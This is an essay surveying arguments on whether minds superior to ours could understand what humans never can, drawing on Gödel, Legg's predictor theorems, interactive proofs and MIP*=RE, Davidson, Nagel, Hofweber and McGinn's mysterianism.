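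*Incompleteness for stably consistent formal systems* (2020) questions how much the disjunction means when nobody has said what an ideal mathematician is. Real mathematicians correct their mistakes, and a machine allowed to correct itself can do more than one that isn't. For example, it could answer "runs forever" about every program, then run the program and change its answer if the program stopped. Each answer would change at most once and end up right, although there would be no general way to tell whether an answer was final. So if we idealise a mathematician by counting only the answers she would settle on after endless corrections, we may be giving her powers her mind doesn't have.

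Neither half of the disjunction implies that some mind surpasses ours. If humans surpass every machine, no superintelligence running on an ordinary computer could do everything an ideal mathematician can. If there are truths that no human could prove, another mind might prove some of them, but only by starting from an axiom that humans have no way to establish. We could check every later step of the proof without seeing why the axiom was true. Such a proof would come close to a thought beyond human grasp, but Gödel's argument does not show that any mind could know the axiom to be true. If the other mind were also equivalent to a machine, there would be truths that it could not prove either.

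### Does understanding a mind require a copy of it?

Yampolskiy's pigeonhole argument, that a brain has too few states to represent a much larger mind, would be a shorter way to establish a strict tier, but it works only if understanding something requires a separate mental state for each of its states. We understand many things without that. For example, a mechanical counter with enough wheels has more possible states than any brain, but anyone who has seen how one wheel moves the next when it passes from 9 to 0 understands the whole counter and can work out what follows any reading.

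Another argument in *The Universe of Minds* suggests the same conclusion. To prove that infinitely many minds are possible, Yampolskiy imagines a mind with a favourite number, then creates new minds by repeatedly adding one to that number. Some of these minds have favourite numbers with more digits than a human brain could store. We could not memorise such a number, but we would otherwise understand that mind just as well as the original.

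Yampolskiy (2019) counts explanations instead of states. There are 2ᴺ strings of *N* binary digits but only 2ᴺ − 1 shorter strings, so no method can shorten every string without losing information. He infers that some of an AI's decisions will have no accurate explanation simpler than the AI itself. However, a string that nobody can shorten has no pattern to exploit, so a greater mind could not shorten it either. Likewise, if a decision has no simpler explanation, we are not missing a hidden reason for it that a greater mind would grasp.

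In *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026), Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues suggest that language models may use distinctions that humans have no adequate concept for. They treat any set of a neural network's possible internal states as a property of the network, and show that if there are infinitely many states, there are more properties than finite descriptions.

The proof is another diagonal argument. Every finite description is a string of symbols, so we can put all the descriptions in an endless list. We can also make an endless list of states. We then define a new property that the first state has if and only if it lacks the first property described, the second state has if and only if it lacks the second, and so on. The new property differs from each described property in at least one state, so it has no description on the list.

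This limits every mind that uses finite descriptions, including minds far superior to ours. A superintelligence could use longer descriptions than we can, but the complete list already includes those, so the result gives it no advantage in kind over us.

Pierucci and colleagues also concede that real networks have only finitely many states. With *N* states there are 2ᴺ properties, and someone could in principle describe each one by listing the states that have it, although the list might be impractically long. They add that most of these properties are arbitrary and that the network does not use them. A property that the network does use has a finite description in the network's program. Whether a person could *grasp* it is a separate question, which they think researchers should investigate by experiment.

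### Legg on powerful predictors

Yampolskiy also suggests a less demanding test, under which one mind understands how another functions if it can accurately predict the other's output. In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), the computer scientist Shane Legg proved several theorems about what prediction requires.

In Legg's setting, a program prints an endless sequence of 0s and 1s, and a predictor sees the digits so far and guesses the next one. The predictor has unlimited time, memory and data. It learns the sequence if, after some point, it makes no more mistakes. He measures the complexity of a sequence or a predictor by the length of the shortest program that produces it.

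For any predictor there is a sequence that it always gets wrong. A program can generate this sequence by running the predictor at each step and printing the opposite of its guess. That program needs only a few more lines than the predictor, so the sequence is hardly more complex than the predictor it defeats. A predictor that learns every sequence up to complexity *n* must therefore have a complexity of about *n* itself. If it were much simpler, the sequence that defeats it would be one of those it was supposed to learn. In symbols, where *c* is a fixed number:

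K(*p*) ≥ *n* − *c*

Legg concludes that powerful predictors must be complex. If a brain has a fixed complexity, some predictors are more powerful than any brain could be on its own. But a person who has the text of a more complex predictor can follow its instructions, and the person and the text together are as complex as the predictor. This is emulation again. It requires as much time as before, and it is just as doubtful whether she would understand anything.

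A simple mind can also predict some very complex things. A sequence that begins with a million random digits and continues with 0s forever is very complex, but a predictor that always guesses 0 will be right about every digit after the first million. Defeating even the most powerful predictor doesn't take a superior mind, because a program only a few lines longer than the predictor's own can do it.

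Another of Legg's theorems makes the gap look much less important in practice. He describes a short predictor that tries all programs within a limit on length and time, and raises both limits with every digit. It learns every sequence for which some program, from some point on, always reaches the *n*th digit in fewer than 2ⁿ steps. For the hundredth digit, 2ⁿ steps would take our machine with 10¹⁵ steps a second about 40 million years. Sequences that require a complex predictor are therefore so slow to compute that no mind in our universe could print much of one. The short predictor can learn all the others, but it needs an absurd amount of time.

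Legg also shows that people cannot always *prove* how powerful a predictor is. Suppose a program searched through all proofs from some set of axioms until it found a proof that a particular predictor learns every sequence up to complexity *n*, and then printed that predictor. The program would be short, because it would contain little more than the axioms and the number *n*. But the predictor it printed would have a complexity of about *n*, and when *n* is large enough, a short program can't print anything that complex. So beyond some value of *n*, there are powerful predictors that no proof from those axioms can identify. Legg estimates this value at around 1,000 for reasonable choices of axioms and programming language.

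Someone studying a much more powerful mind might therefore have to judge its abilities by its past performance. The same would be true of the mind itself if it reasoned from the same axioms. Legg expects that work on very general prediction methods will eventually become mainly experimental.

### Checking what we cannot solve

Verifying an answer is often much easier than finding it. In an *interactive proof*, a verifier with limited time questions a far more powerful prover whom she does not trust.

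Suppose the verifier has two networks, each with six numbered dots and six lines. In one the lines form a hexagon, and in the other they form two separate triangles. The prover claims that no renumbering of the dots would turn one network into the other. The verifier secretly tosses a coin to choose a network, renumbers its dots at random and sends the prover a list of which dots are joined. The prover has to say which network the verifier chose.

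If the networks are different, the prover can always get this right. If they are the same network drawn in two ways, the list doesn't show which drawing it came from, so even a prover with unlimited powers can only guess. A cheating prover has one chance in two of passing each round, and less than one in a million of passing twenty.

With six dots the verifier can see the difference. With thousands she may have no practical way to find out whether the networks differ, but she can still toss coins and renumber dots. Ji, Natarajan and colleagues (2020) use the general version of this example in *MIP*=RE* and point out that the prover sends only one binary digit. The verifier ends up almost certain that the networks are different without learning what the difference is.

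Computer scientists worked out around 1990 which problems this method can check. Their result, IP = PSPACE, covers the problems that a machine can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. "Moderate" means growing no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. A verifier can check the answer to any such problem in a moderate amount of time if she can toss coins in private, accepts a tiny chance of error, and has a prover with as much computing power as necessary. One such problem is whether a player can force a win in Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. On a very large board, nobody may have time to work this out, but a powerful enough prover could convince a verifier that the player can force a win.

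A verifier can check even more if she questions two provers who cannot communicate, as a detective questions two suspects in separate rooms. Suppose they claim that they can divide the dots of a huge network into two groups so that at least 90 per cent of the lines run between the groups. The verifier picks a line at random and asks each prover which group one of its ends is in. Their answers must agree if she asks both about the same dot, and differ if she asks about opposite ends. When the claim is true, the provers can pass 95 per cent of the time. If no division puts more than 60 per cent of the lines between the groups, they can pass at most 90 per cent of the time, so she can tell the two cases apart by repeating the test enough times. She never has to look at the whole network. In general, two provers can convince her of claims whose written proofs would be exponentially long, too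 long for her to read.

The provers may also share *entangled* particles. They cannot use the particles to send messages, but their measurements can match in ways that no plan made in advance could achieve. In one simple game, each player receives a 0 or a 1 at random and replies with a 0 or a 1. To win, they must give different replies if both received a 1, and the same reply otherwise. Players can win at most 75 per cent of the time without entanglement, and about 85 per cent with it.

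Ji and colleagues proved that entanglement between the provers greatly extends what a verifier can check, although it might have made cheating easier. They showed how to turn any program into a game for two entangled provers. If the program eventually stops, the provers have a strategy that always wins. If it runs forever, they can win at most half the time. An ordinary person with limited time could therefore become convinced that a program stops, even though no machine can solve the halting problem. The general result is written MIP* = RE, where MIP* is the class of problems that a verifier can settle with entangled provers, and RE is the class of problems for which a machine can confirm every "yes" answer in a finite time.

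The conditions are extreme. In lecture notes from the University of Maryland, the provers have unlimited computing power, can solve even uncomputable problems, and may share infinite amounts of entanglement, but they cannot communicate. The verifier needs only ordinary equipment and a moderate amount of time. No computable formula gives the amount of entanglement the provers need for a given program. If one did, a machine could solve the halting problem by itself by searching through all strategies up to that size.

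The theorem also covers only "yes" answers. A prover with an oracle could convince us that a program stops, but in this setting there is no general way to convince us that one runs forever. *MIPco=coRE* (2025) concerns a different mathematical model of entanglement, in which the provers' powers are linked to the opposite problem of confirming that a program never stops.

Ji and colleagues' proof is more than 200 pages long, and its original version relied on an earlier result that turned out to have a gap. They replaced that part, and *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP*=RE* (Lu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) presents a machine-checked proof of the replacement.

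MIP* = RE also answered a question that the mathematician Alain Connes had raised in 1976, by implying that finite arrays of numbers cannot always approximate certain infinite ones. Specialists in his field now had an answer that came from computer science. Quanta Magazine's *Graced With Knowledge, Mathematicians Seek to Understand* (2020) compared them to people whom aliens had given certifiably correct answers, with no account of how the aliens had found them. Unlike those people, the mathematicians had the whole proof and could set about learning it.

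## Could we recognise a mind we cannot translate? Davidson, Nagel and Hofweber

Mathematicians could read the proof of MIP* = RE because they knew the language it was written in. A mind far above ours might have no language we could learn. The American philosopher Donald Davidson argued that we cannot make sense of a language we could never translate. If he is right, the idea of a mind wholly beyond human understanding is incoherent.

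### Davidson's argument

In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, Davidson (1973) was answering writers who believed that different peoples or periods see the world through different "conceptual schemes", or systems of concepts. He was not thinking of superior minds. Historian of science Thomas Kuhn wrote that scientists in different traditions live in different worlds. Linguist Benjamin Lee Whorf thought that the language of the Hopi of Arizona contains a metaphysics we cannot line up with the one in English. Davidson noticed that Kuhn describes the older science in modern terms and that Whorf explains Hopi sentences in English, and he concluded that the differences are not so extreme if we can do that.

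Davidson treats schemes as languages, so that two people share a scheme if we can translate one's language into the other's. The speaker of a wholly alien scheme would have a language of which we could translate no significant part. His case against this runs roughly as follows:

1. To count something as a speaker, we have to credit it with beliefs, desires and intentions.
2. We cannot credit it with detailed beliefs unless we can interpret what it says.
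3. We cannot interpret what it says unless we assume that it agrees with us about most things.
4. So if we could interpret nothing it said, we would have no grounds for calling it a speaker at all.

The second step is plausible for complicated beliefs. We can tell from a dog's behaviour that it wants to go out, but nothing in its behaviour would show that it expects interest rates to fall.

Davidson explains the third step with two kinds of sailing boat, the ketch and the yawl, which differ in where the smaller mast stands. If a ketch sails past and your companion calls it a yawl, he may have mistaken it for a yawl, or he may use "yawl" to mean ketch. If his eyesight is good and he has a clear view, you will probably decide that he uses the word differently. You can decide this only because you already assume he agrees with you about nearly everything else in front of you.

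We have even less to go on with an unknown language. Suppose a stranger says "gavo" whenever it rains. She may mean that it is raining, or she may mean that it is dry and be wrong every time. Unless we assume she is mostly right, we can make her words mean anything. Davidson calls this assumption *charity* and thinks we must make it.

Davidson argues that we have no clear idea of a language that is largely true but that we cannot translate. He relies on the logician Alfred Tarski, who held that a theory of truth for a language must give the conditions under which each sentence is true. For German, the theory must imply that "Schnee ist weiß" is true if and only if snow is white. Here "snow is white" translates the German sentence. Davidson infers that we cannot separate our idea of truth from translation.

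This is the weakest part of the argument. We may be unable to write the second half of the statement even though the sentence has a meaning. Before Michael Ventris deciphered the Bronze Age script Linear B in 1952, scholars had good reason to think the tablets held records and that some were accurate. Davidson could fairly reply that scholars had already partly interpreted the tablets, since they could recognise numerals and pictures of goods. But the records would have been just as accurate if nobody had ever deciphered them.

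### When only part of a language resists translation

A higher mind might share most of our thoughts and have others as well. Davidson deals with this kind of case more briefly. When people accept sentences that we reject, we can decide that they have different concepts or different opinions, as with the yawl, and no evidence forces us to choose one over the other. He concludes that we "could not be in a position to judge" that anyone had concepts or beliefs *radically* different from ours.

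That leaves room for smaller differences. Davidson accepts that one language may have words that match nothing in another, and he thinks we can be clear about such failures of translation when we can translate most of the rest. Suppose visitors from another planet chat with us in fluent English about food and the weather, but also describe some things as "florn". Asked separately, the visitors all pick out the same things, but no human ever learns to do so, even with explanation. By Davidson's standards, we would have good reason to think the visitors have a concept we lack. If no human could ever acquire it, that would be enough for a strict tier.

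Davidson also says that he will ignore cases in which translation works in only one direction. We would expect such cases in a hierarchy of minds, where the higher minds could translate everything we say but we could translate only some of what they say.

### Nagel's nine-year-olds

Thomas Nagel replied to Davidson in *The View from Nowhere* (1986), accusing him of a form of idealism, the view that reality depends in some way on minds. *Thomas Nagel's view that Davidson is an idealist* gives a simple version of the thesis Nagel was attacking. In this version, nothing could exist unless "one of us" could conceive of it, where "one of us" means someone whose mental capacities are not much above or below Nagel's own.

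Nagel asks us to imagine people whose mental age never goes beyond nine. They talk, form beliefs and find things out, but they can never understand general relativity. Suppose they are the only people in existence, and one of them wonders whether the world contains things that people like him could never understand. If he decided that it did, he would be right, although he could not give an example.

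Nagel imagines people who never develop mentally beyond the age of nine. One of them might object, as Davidson would, that nobody can make sense of a truth that their language could never express. If this persuaded the others that nothing lay beyond their understanding, they would be wrong, because starlight would still bend as it passed the sun, and they could never understand why.

Nagel then applies the same reasoning to adults. There might be beings whose understanding exceeds ours as ours exceeds the nine-year-olds', and they could truly say that we will never understand certain things. Even if no such beings existed, there would still be things we cannot understand.

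Nagel's example of the nine-year-olds shows that people can speak in general terms about what they cannot specify, so the claim that something lies beyond us is meaningful. It does not show that the claim is true. We know what the nine-year-olds are missing because we understand relativity, but we have no similar view of what we might be missing ourselves. Someone could accept everything Nagel says about nine-year-olds and still think that ordinary adults have crossed a threshold that the children have not.

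The example also depends on who counts as one of us. The philosopher T. R. Edward points out that Nagel never defines "us", although Nagel clearly leaves out people with a permanent mental age of nine. If we included anyone who could become an adult thinker through surgery or training, relativity would no longer be beyond the group's understanding.

A defender of Davidson can reply that we could translate nearly everything the nine-year-olds say, and they could translate much of what we say, so this is only a partial failure of translation, which Davidson allowed for. This reply saves his argument about total failure, but the defender has accepted that a mind could be mostly intelligible to us and still have some thoughts we could never understand.

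The defender might also object that Nagel simply stipulates that the nine-year-olds can never learn. Languages grow, and real nine-year-olds keep learning new words. If Nagel's cannot, we would want to know what stops them and whether anything similar stops us.

In *Is Nagel Davidsonible?*, Borgoni and Pedroso set out a more general Davidsonian reply. They take Nagel to assume a world that is independent of any point of view but that we can approach from many. Davidson thinks this assumption depends on a distinction between a conceptual scheme and the raw content it organises, and he rejects that distinction as unintelligible. The example of the nine-year-olds, however, requires only that light bends near the sun and that they cannot understand why.

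### What exists and what we could have reason to believe

Davidson's conclusion about partial failure of translation concerns what we could judge. His conclusion about total failure is stronger, because he thinks we cannot even make sense of it. He does not conclude in either case that all minds are like ours. He warns that it would be just as wrong to say that all speakers share a single conceptual scheme, because if we cannot intelligibly say that schemes differ, nor can we intelligibly say that they are one.

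Showing that no mind is beyond us would require the further premise that a creature has only those thoughts that an interpreter could discover. Davidson accepted something close to this, writing in a 1983 paper that a fully informed interpreter could learn all there is to learn about what a speaker means. But the interpreter need not be human, so a species whose members understood one another would satisfy the premise even if no human could understand them.

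Davidson considers a similar case in which we can translate Saturnian into English and the Saturnians can translate Plutonian into Saturnian, but nobody can translate Plutonian into English. He asks how we would know that the Saturnians were really *translating*. We might check whether their reports come true. Suppose a Saturnian listens to a Plutonian broadcast and tells us that a comet will appear beside a certain star on Tuesday, and it does. If this went on for years, we would have good evidence that the broadcasts carried information, that the Saturnian understood them, and that we understood the Saturnian.

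### Recognising a mind by its results

We can expect a chess champion to win without being able to predict her moves, so perhaps we could recognise a mind by its results without translating its thoughts. Suppose alien visitors exchange signals that nobody can decode, then move their ships behind the moon a few hours before every solar flare. We would conclude that they expect the flare and want to avoid it.

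In doing so we would already have interpreted them a little, by crediting them with a belief and a desire about things we know. It is therefore hard to describe a mind that we could not interpret at all but whose results we could recognise. Results alone are also weak evidence of thought. Natural selection produced the eye and a barometer indicates coming storms, though neither thinks.

In *Idealism and the Identity Theory of Truth*, Trueman (2020) describes a better test. He imagines 31st-century physicists whose small talk we can translate but whose technical conversation we can't. They don't say certain sentences until they have the right evidence, and they draw inferences that combine sentences we understand with sentences we don't. For example, a physicist might read a dial, say something we can't translate, and conclude that a lamp will light in nine seconds. If the lamp lights, and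 her colleagues reason the same way from the same reading, the untranslated sentence probably means something, whereas a barometer gives us no such evidence of meaning.

We could therefore have good evidence of thoughts that we had not translated, and researchers face a similar problem with the internal states of language models. Evidence that we *never could* translate them is much harder to find. Trueman points out that no language of a thousand years ago could express quantum mechanics, because none had words for concepts such as superposition. But people of that time had much the same brains as we do, and a child of theirs raised today could study physics. If patient aliens tried to teach us for several centuries and failed, that would be better evidence of a permanent limit, though the failure might still be due to poor teaching.

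### Hofweber on facts we cannot represent

The philosopher Thomas Hofweber starts from facts instead of minds. In *Are There Ineffable Aspects of Reality?* (2018), he calls a fact *ineffable* if humans could not represent it in thought or language even with unlimited time and memory. The distances between all the grains of sand on earth would take far too long to list, but they are not ineffable, because we could state each one. As a test, he imagines a creature that understands some truth and has mastered our language. The truth is ineffable if the creature could not communicate it to us however hard it tried.

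Hofweber first gives several arguments that there are facts we cannot represent. Our minds evolved to deal with medium-sized objects, so it would be surprising if they were equipped to represent everything. A honeybee can represent where the nectar is but not that Greece has an economic crisis, and aliens or gods might likewise represent facts that we cannot. Like Nagel, Hofweber adds that those facts would exist even if the aliens or gods did not. Another argument is that there are more real numbers than sentences to state facts about them. Finally, what is true and what we can represent seem to be two different things, so a perfect match between them would need an explanation.

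Hofweber is more concerned about missing structure than missing words, because the aliens could tell us their name for an object we had never heard of. "The grass is wet" attributes a property to an object. "The grass is wet because it rained" has a different structure and needs the word "because". Some facts might only be expressible with a structure that no human sentence or thought could have.

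If there are many such facts, it is odd that we never seem to run into one. Hofweber explains this with an analogy to the integers. Adding, subtracting or multiplying any two integers always gives another integer, so a being that knew only these numbers and operations would never arrive at ½, although infinitely many fractions lie between each integer and the next. If it learned to divide, it would find them at once. In the same way, the causes and explanations of the facts we can state may always be facts we can state. Aquinas made a similar point when he denied that repeated abstraction from material things would ever lead us to understand an angel.

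The comparison explains why we would have no direct evidence of ineffable facts, but it gives us no reason to believe in them. Any such reason has to come from the other arguments, which Hofweber also rejects.

He thinks they all assume that facts exist independently of us and that a mind may capture more or fewer of them. He compares talk of facts with other uses of the word "something". If a girl wants a unicorn, then she wants something, although there are no unicorns. Here "something" only marks a place that words such as "a unicorn" could fill, and does not refer to a member of any collection.

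On Hofweber's view, "John said something" is short for a list joined by "or" that covers every sentence of the speaker's language: John said that grass is green, or John said that snow is white, and so on. "We can represent every fact" is short for a similar list joined by "and": we can represent that grass is green, and we can represent that snow is white, and so on. Everything on the second list is true, because we represent a fact by stating it, so there are no ineffable facts. Hofweber also lets words such as "it" stand for any object, named or not. The sentence "It is a real number" then covers all the real numbers, which answers the counting argument.

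Hofweber concludes that aliens might have better spaceships and conquer us easily, but they could not represent any fact that we could not represent. On his view, an alien inscription that we could not translate even in principle would have no content. He argues that even if the aliens had something grander than truth, which we can call truth\*, we would not be missing any facts by lacking it, because truth\* is not truth. This is close to Davidson's position, but Hofweber reaches it through an account of what we do when we talk about facts, without relying on Davidson's theory of meaning.

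Hofweber (2023) develops this into a form of idealism in *Idealism and the Harmony of Thought and Reality*. He holds that human minds constrain what facts there are but do not construct them, and that *things* are completely independent of us.

### Objections to Hofweber

It seems strange that the grammar of "something" could settle what aliens can think. Hofweber compares his view with that of a man who claims to own everything because he uses "everything" to mean only his own possessions. Hofweber answers that the man restricts the word and gets its meaning wrong, whereas Hofweber's own account leaves it unrestricted and describes how it really works in talk about facts. He considers how the word works a largely empirical question and believes the evidence favours him, but he does not claim to have settled it in the paper.

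Nagel's nine-year-olds are a problem for this view as well. If their word "everything" works as Hofweber thinks ours does, one of them could truly say, in his own language, "We can represent every fact," yet never understand relativity. The sentence might be true in our language in the same unhelpful way. Hofweber would reply that we could not truly describe any alien as having noticed a fact we had missed. But someone who worries about a higher tier wants to know whether we are in the nine-year-olds' position, and she can't learn that from the truth of "We can represent every fact."

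Trueman agrees with Hofweber that phrases such as "that grass is green" do not name things, but denies that this rules out ineffable facts. He thinks we can also generalise about *how the world is*, without treating facts as things or listing English sentences. We can then say that the world may be some way our thoughts cannot represent, and he finds nothing incoherent in that. His example of the physicists is meant to show why we need this way of talking. Hofweber's view implies that present-day English can already express all the physics of the 31st century, at least if we add names for any new objects. Hofweber accepts this implication, but Trueman finds it implausible.

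Hofweber objects to this way of reading "something". Suppose I know that either Daniel or the fact that Simon hasn't eaten is annoying Simon, but I don't know which. I can still conclude that something is annoying him. Trueman seems to need one kind of "something" for people and another for facts, and then neither would cover both possibilities. Trueman replies that Hofweber has the same difficulty. If "that he hasn't eaten" names nothing, then "is annoying Simon" cannot describe what the clause names, as it does with "Daniel". The dispute about English is unresolved, but Trueman has shown that we can stop treating facts as things without accepting that humans can represent them all.

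Other philosophers think that languages could differ from ours in structure. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Alien Structure* discusses a book in which Matti Eklund imagines aliens whose language has no nouns, verbs or adjectives. They learn our language and find it incredible that reality could contain what would make our sentences true. Eklund argues that such languages are possible, since it would be a miracle if the languages we know included every possible kind. But these aliens are only as advanced as we are, and the puzzlement may be mutual, which would not put either side in a higher tier.

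Even if Hofweber is right, there could still be a strict tier. His concern is whether we can state a fact, and he says we may be able to state something without being able to comprehend it. A child can repeat that the first *n* odd numbers add up to *n* squared long before she sees why. Similarly, a higher mind might see why some truth holds when no human ever could, even though we can state it.

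### Unknowable truths and Fitch's paradox

In 1963 the logician Frederic Fitch published a short proof that if there are truths nobody ever knows, there are also truths nobody *could* know. Hofweber mentions the number of grains of sand on earth on 18 February 1923. It was either odd or even, and presumably nobody will ever know which. If it was odd, then the sentence "The number was odd, and nobody ever knows that it was odd" is true. But nobody could know this, because anyone who did would know that the number was odd, which would make the second half false. The result is known as a paradox because those who believe that every truth *could* be known seem forced to accept that every truth *is* known by somebody at some time.

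Fitch's proof gives us no reason to believe in tiers. We understand the sentence about the sand, though we cannot know that it is true, and neither could a far greater mind. If we change "nobody" to "no human", an alien that had counted the grains could know that the sentence was true and we could not, but we would still understand it. There are also truths that we can know and the alien cannot. Suppose we know that a certain coin landed heads, and the alien never will. Then we can know both that the coin landed heads and that the alien never knows it, but the alien cannot know both together.

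## Cognitive closure: are some problems closed to human minds?

Davidson and Hofweber argued from what language can express. Other philosophers have started with the human brain and asked whether, as an evolved organ, it has limits like any other.

### Problems and mysteries

In *Reflections on Language* (1975), the linguist Noam Chomsky divided unanswered questions into *problems*, which human minds are equipped to solve, and *mysteries*, which they are not. How parents pass traits to their children was a problem, since biologists eventually found the answer in DNA. In one of Chomsky's examples, a rat can learn to turn right at every second junction in a maze but never learns to turn right at every prime-numbered junction. He expects some questions to be beyond humans in the same way.

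Chomsky's reason comes from his work on language. He argues that children hear too few sentences to work out the rules of grammar by generalising, and concludes that they are born knowing roughly what a human grammar can be like. That inborn knowledge would also stop them from picking up a language with a very different grammar. Vlerick explains that Chomsky later proposed a similar inborn "science-forming faculty", which both makes some theories available to us and puts others out of reach.

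The philosopher Jerry Fodor gave a more general argument in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983). Vlerick sets it out roughly like this:

1. Human minds have some built-in structure. (A brick has none, and it learns nothing.)
2. Built-in structure restricts the beliefs that a mind can form.
3. A mind with restricted beliefs cannot form some true and important ones.
4. So some important truths are beyond human minds.

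Vlerick (2017), in *How Our Biology Constrains Our Science*, rejects the third step, because a restriction might rule out only some ways of representing a truth. He imagines a creature that locates points on a map by two numbers, and another that divides the map into squares, then divides the square containing the point into smaller squares, and so on. The second creature might be unable to use numbers, but it can locate any point as precisely as the first. Similarly, he argues, alien scientists might use representations that we could never understand, without any part of the world being closed to us.

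Turing's universal machine is another reason to doubt the third step, since its short, fixed list of rules is enough to emulate any other ordinary machine. So a definite structure doesn't automatically make a mind more limited than others. But neither example proves that humans are unlimited. Vlerick's two creatures can both describe location as precisely as they like, whereas a creature that could only tell "near" from "far" would miss most facts about location. We don't know whether we are more like Vlerick's creatures or this more limited one.

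Fodor also thought that all our basic concepts are inborn and that we form new ones only by combining them. If so, we might be unable to form the concepts needed for a true science. Vlerick finds Fodor's view of concepts hard to believe, since it implies that Aristotle was born with the building blocks of "proton" and "computer".

Chomsky and Fodor expect some questions to be mysteries but don't claim to know which ones. Their arguments are about minds in general, and Chomsky doubts that anyone could draw a sharp line between problems and mysteries. McGinn tried to prove that one particular question is a mystery.

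### McGinn on consciousness

In *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), McGinn defines cognitive closure for types of mind. Each type has its own ways of forming concepts, and therefore its own limits.

McGinn distinguishes cognitive closure from *perceptual* closure, which only means that a creature cannot perceive something. Humans can't see ultraviolet light, but physicists understand it well, because people can form hypotheses about things they do not perceive. The philosopher David Hume held that all our ideas are copies of what we have perceived. McGinn thinks Hume was wrong about people, but that a mind limited in this way is possible and that dogs and monkeys may have one. Such a mind could never form the idea of a molecule. It might notice that the pressure of a sealed gas rises with its temperature and wonder why, but it could never understand the answer.

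McGinn thinks we are in this position with consciousness. We know that activity in the brain produces experiences such as pain and the taste of coffee, but not how. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The brain does not produce experience by a miracle, so it must have some natural property that explains how it does so. Call this property P.
2. We cannot find P by looking inward. Introspection reveals a pain, but not how the pain depends on the brain.
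3. We cannot find P by looking at the brain. Our senses show us things arranged in space, and no arrangement in space would make it clear why there is any experience.
4. We cannot infer P from what we see in the brain. We need only physical concepts to explain physical observations, so nothing we observe there would ever require us to introduce P.
5. We have no other way to form a concept of P, so we are cognitively closed to it.

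McGinn thinks that if we could understand P, the link between the brain and experience would seem as ordinary as the link between the liver and bile. He does not conclude that consciousness itself is strange. The view that humans cannot solve the problem is known as *mysterianism*.

McGinn adds an argument based on Nagel's bat. A full theory of how brains produce experience would cover bats, and he thinks that anyone who understood it would know what a bat's sonar experience is like. Since we cannot know that, he concludes that we cannot have the full theory. But his argument doesn't rule out a theory of *human* experience, as he partly acknowledges. We might also understand why bats are conscious at all without knowing what each of their experiences is like.

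The third step depends heavily on what we can imagine. Işıkgil's *A Study on McGinn's Mysterianism* (2016) reports that the philosopher James Garvey calls this an "alarmingly weak reason" and points out that people once found it unimaginable that the earth moves. Işıkgil replies that astronomers had only lacked evidence about the earth, whereas nobody can observe consciousness in a brain. That difference is real, but it shows only that we can't *see* consciousness there and leaves open whether a spatial property could explain it.

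McGinn's fourth step is weaker still, because it applies only to what researchers can infer from the brain alone, and they can also ask people what they are experiencing. Işıkgil mentions a proposal to stimulate a person's brain while the person describes the effects, which surgeons have done with conscious patients since the early twentieth century. These observations include reports of experience, so an explanation of them would have to include whatever connects the brain to experience.

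McGinn could reply that this method will only ever produce a list of which brain events go with which experiences. But scientists have often started with a list like this and ended with a new concept. In the nineteenth century, physicists knew that an electric current deflects a compass needle, and Michael Faraday and James Clerk Maxwell explained this and much else with the idea of a field, which nobody had seen. McGinn has not shown that something similar can't happen with consciousness.

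People also have a poor record of identifying mysteries. McGinn's forerunner John Locke believed we would never know what makes solid things solid, and McGinn admits that Locke now seems to have been wrong about our grasp of the physical world. Physicists explain solidity by the electrical forces between atoms and a quantum rule that prevents electrons from sharing the same state. McGinn also changed his mind about free will. In 1989 he thought the idea was incoherent, but by 1993 he included free will among the problems that have a natural answer we can never reach.

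### Closed to us, open to another mind

A problem that is closed to one type of mind may be open to another. McGinn calls this *relative* closure and gives the example of arithmetic, which is closed to armadillos but not to us. A problem is *absolutely* closed if no possible mind could solve it. He does not decide which kind applies to consciousness, but says he would not be surprised if it were absolute.

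If the closure is only relative, only a mind very different from ours could solve the problem. It would need concepts of the brain and of experience that came from neither perception nor introspection, and McGinn suggests that it might think about the brain and experience somewhat as we think about numbers. He says that our descendants would remain baffled however large their brains became, as long as they formed their concepts as we do. Kant had said much the same about reasoners like us trying to explain a blade of grass.

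Such a mind would have a thought we could never have, but it might not be superior to ours. McGinn suspects that the explanation of consciousness is quite simple, because consciousness appeared early in evolution, well before language. He also suggests that the habits of thought that make us good at physics may make us bad at this problem. A creature with different habits might find consciousness obvious and never understand why planets move as they do. Each kind of mind would then be closed to something the other understood.

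### The analogy with other animals

McGinn also has a more general reason to expect that humans have limits, which doesn't depend on consciousness. Minds, like bodies, are products of evolution, and the minds of other animals are closed to many things. A monkey, for example, cannot grasp what an electron is. Human minds evolved too, so we should expect that some things are closed to us.

The psychologist William James used a similar argument in 1895. He imagined that his terrier bites a boy and the boy's father demands compensation. The dog could be present for the whole negotiation and see the money change hands without understanding any of it. James thought we might be just as ignorant of the meaning of events around us.

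An analogy of this kind can make a conclusion plausible but does not prove it. Demircioglu (2016), in *On an Argument from Analogy for the Possibility of Human Cognitive Closure*, compares McGinn's argument with the philosopher Thomas Reid's argument that there might be life on other planets because, like the earth, they are lit by the sun and have moons. These similarities gave people a reason to take the idea seriously.

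The philosophers Daniel Dennett and Uriah Kriegel think the analogy fails because other animals do not understand the question. Dennett points out that the monkey is not baffled by electrons, "not even a little bit". Kriegel says that trigonometry poses no problems for rats, because a creature would need to know some trigonometry to have a trigonometric problem. We do understand the question of how the brain produces experience, or we wouldn't be puzzled by it. Dennett says McGinn needs an example of an animal or a person who is baffled by a question and would still be baffled after hearing the right answer.

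Dennett and Kriegel also make the stronger claim that anyone who can understand a question can understand its answer. Dennett borrows the writer Jorge Luis Borges's imaginary library, which contains every possible book. One volume must be the best account of consciousness that anyone could write in under 500 pages of short, grammatical English sentences. Dennett asks why we couldn't understand the book if we can understand every sentence in it.

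One answer to Dennett is that even the best book of that length might not be good enough, if the true explanation needs concepts that nobody can convey in English. Another is that people can understand each sentence of an argument without seeing why its conclusion is true. Dennett could fairly respond that textbooks teach new concepts all the time, and that students who are lost at first often understand them later. His example makes it plausible that we could understand a great deal more, but he assumes that we can learn the solution from English sentences.

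Kriegel argues that nobody understands the question "What is John's weight?" without understanding a possible answer, such as "John weighs 150 pounds". Demircioglu responded in a second paper, *Human cognitive closure and mysterianism* (2017). Işıkgil reports Demircioglu's example of someone who can count only to ten. This person may understand the question perfectly well but not the answer. In general, we need only the concept of an F to ask what an F is, but we also need the concept of a G to understand the answer that an F is a G.

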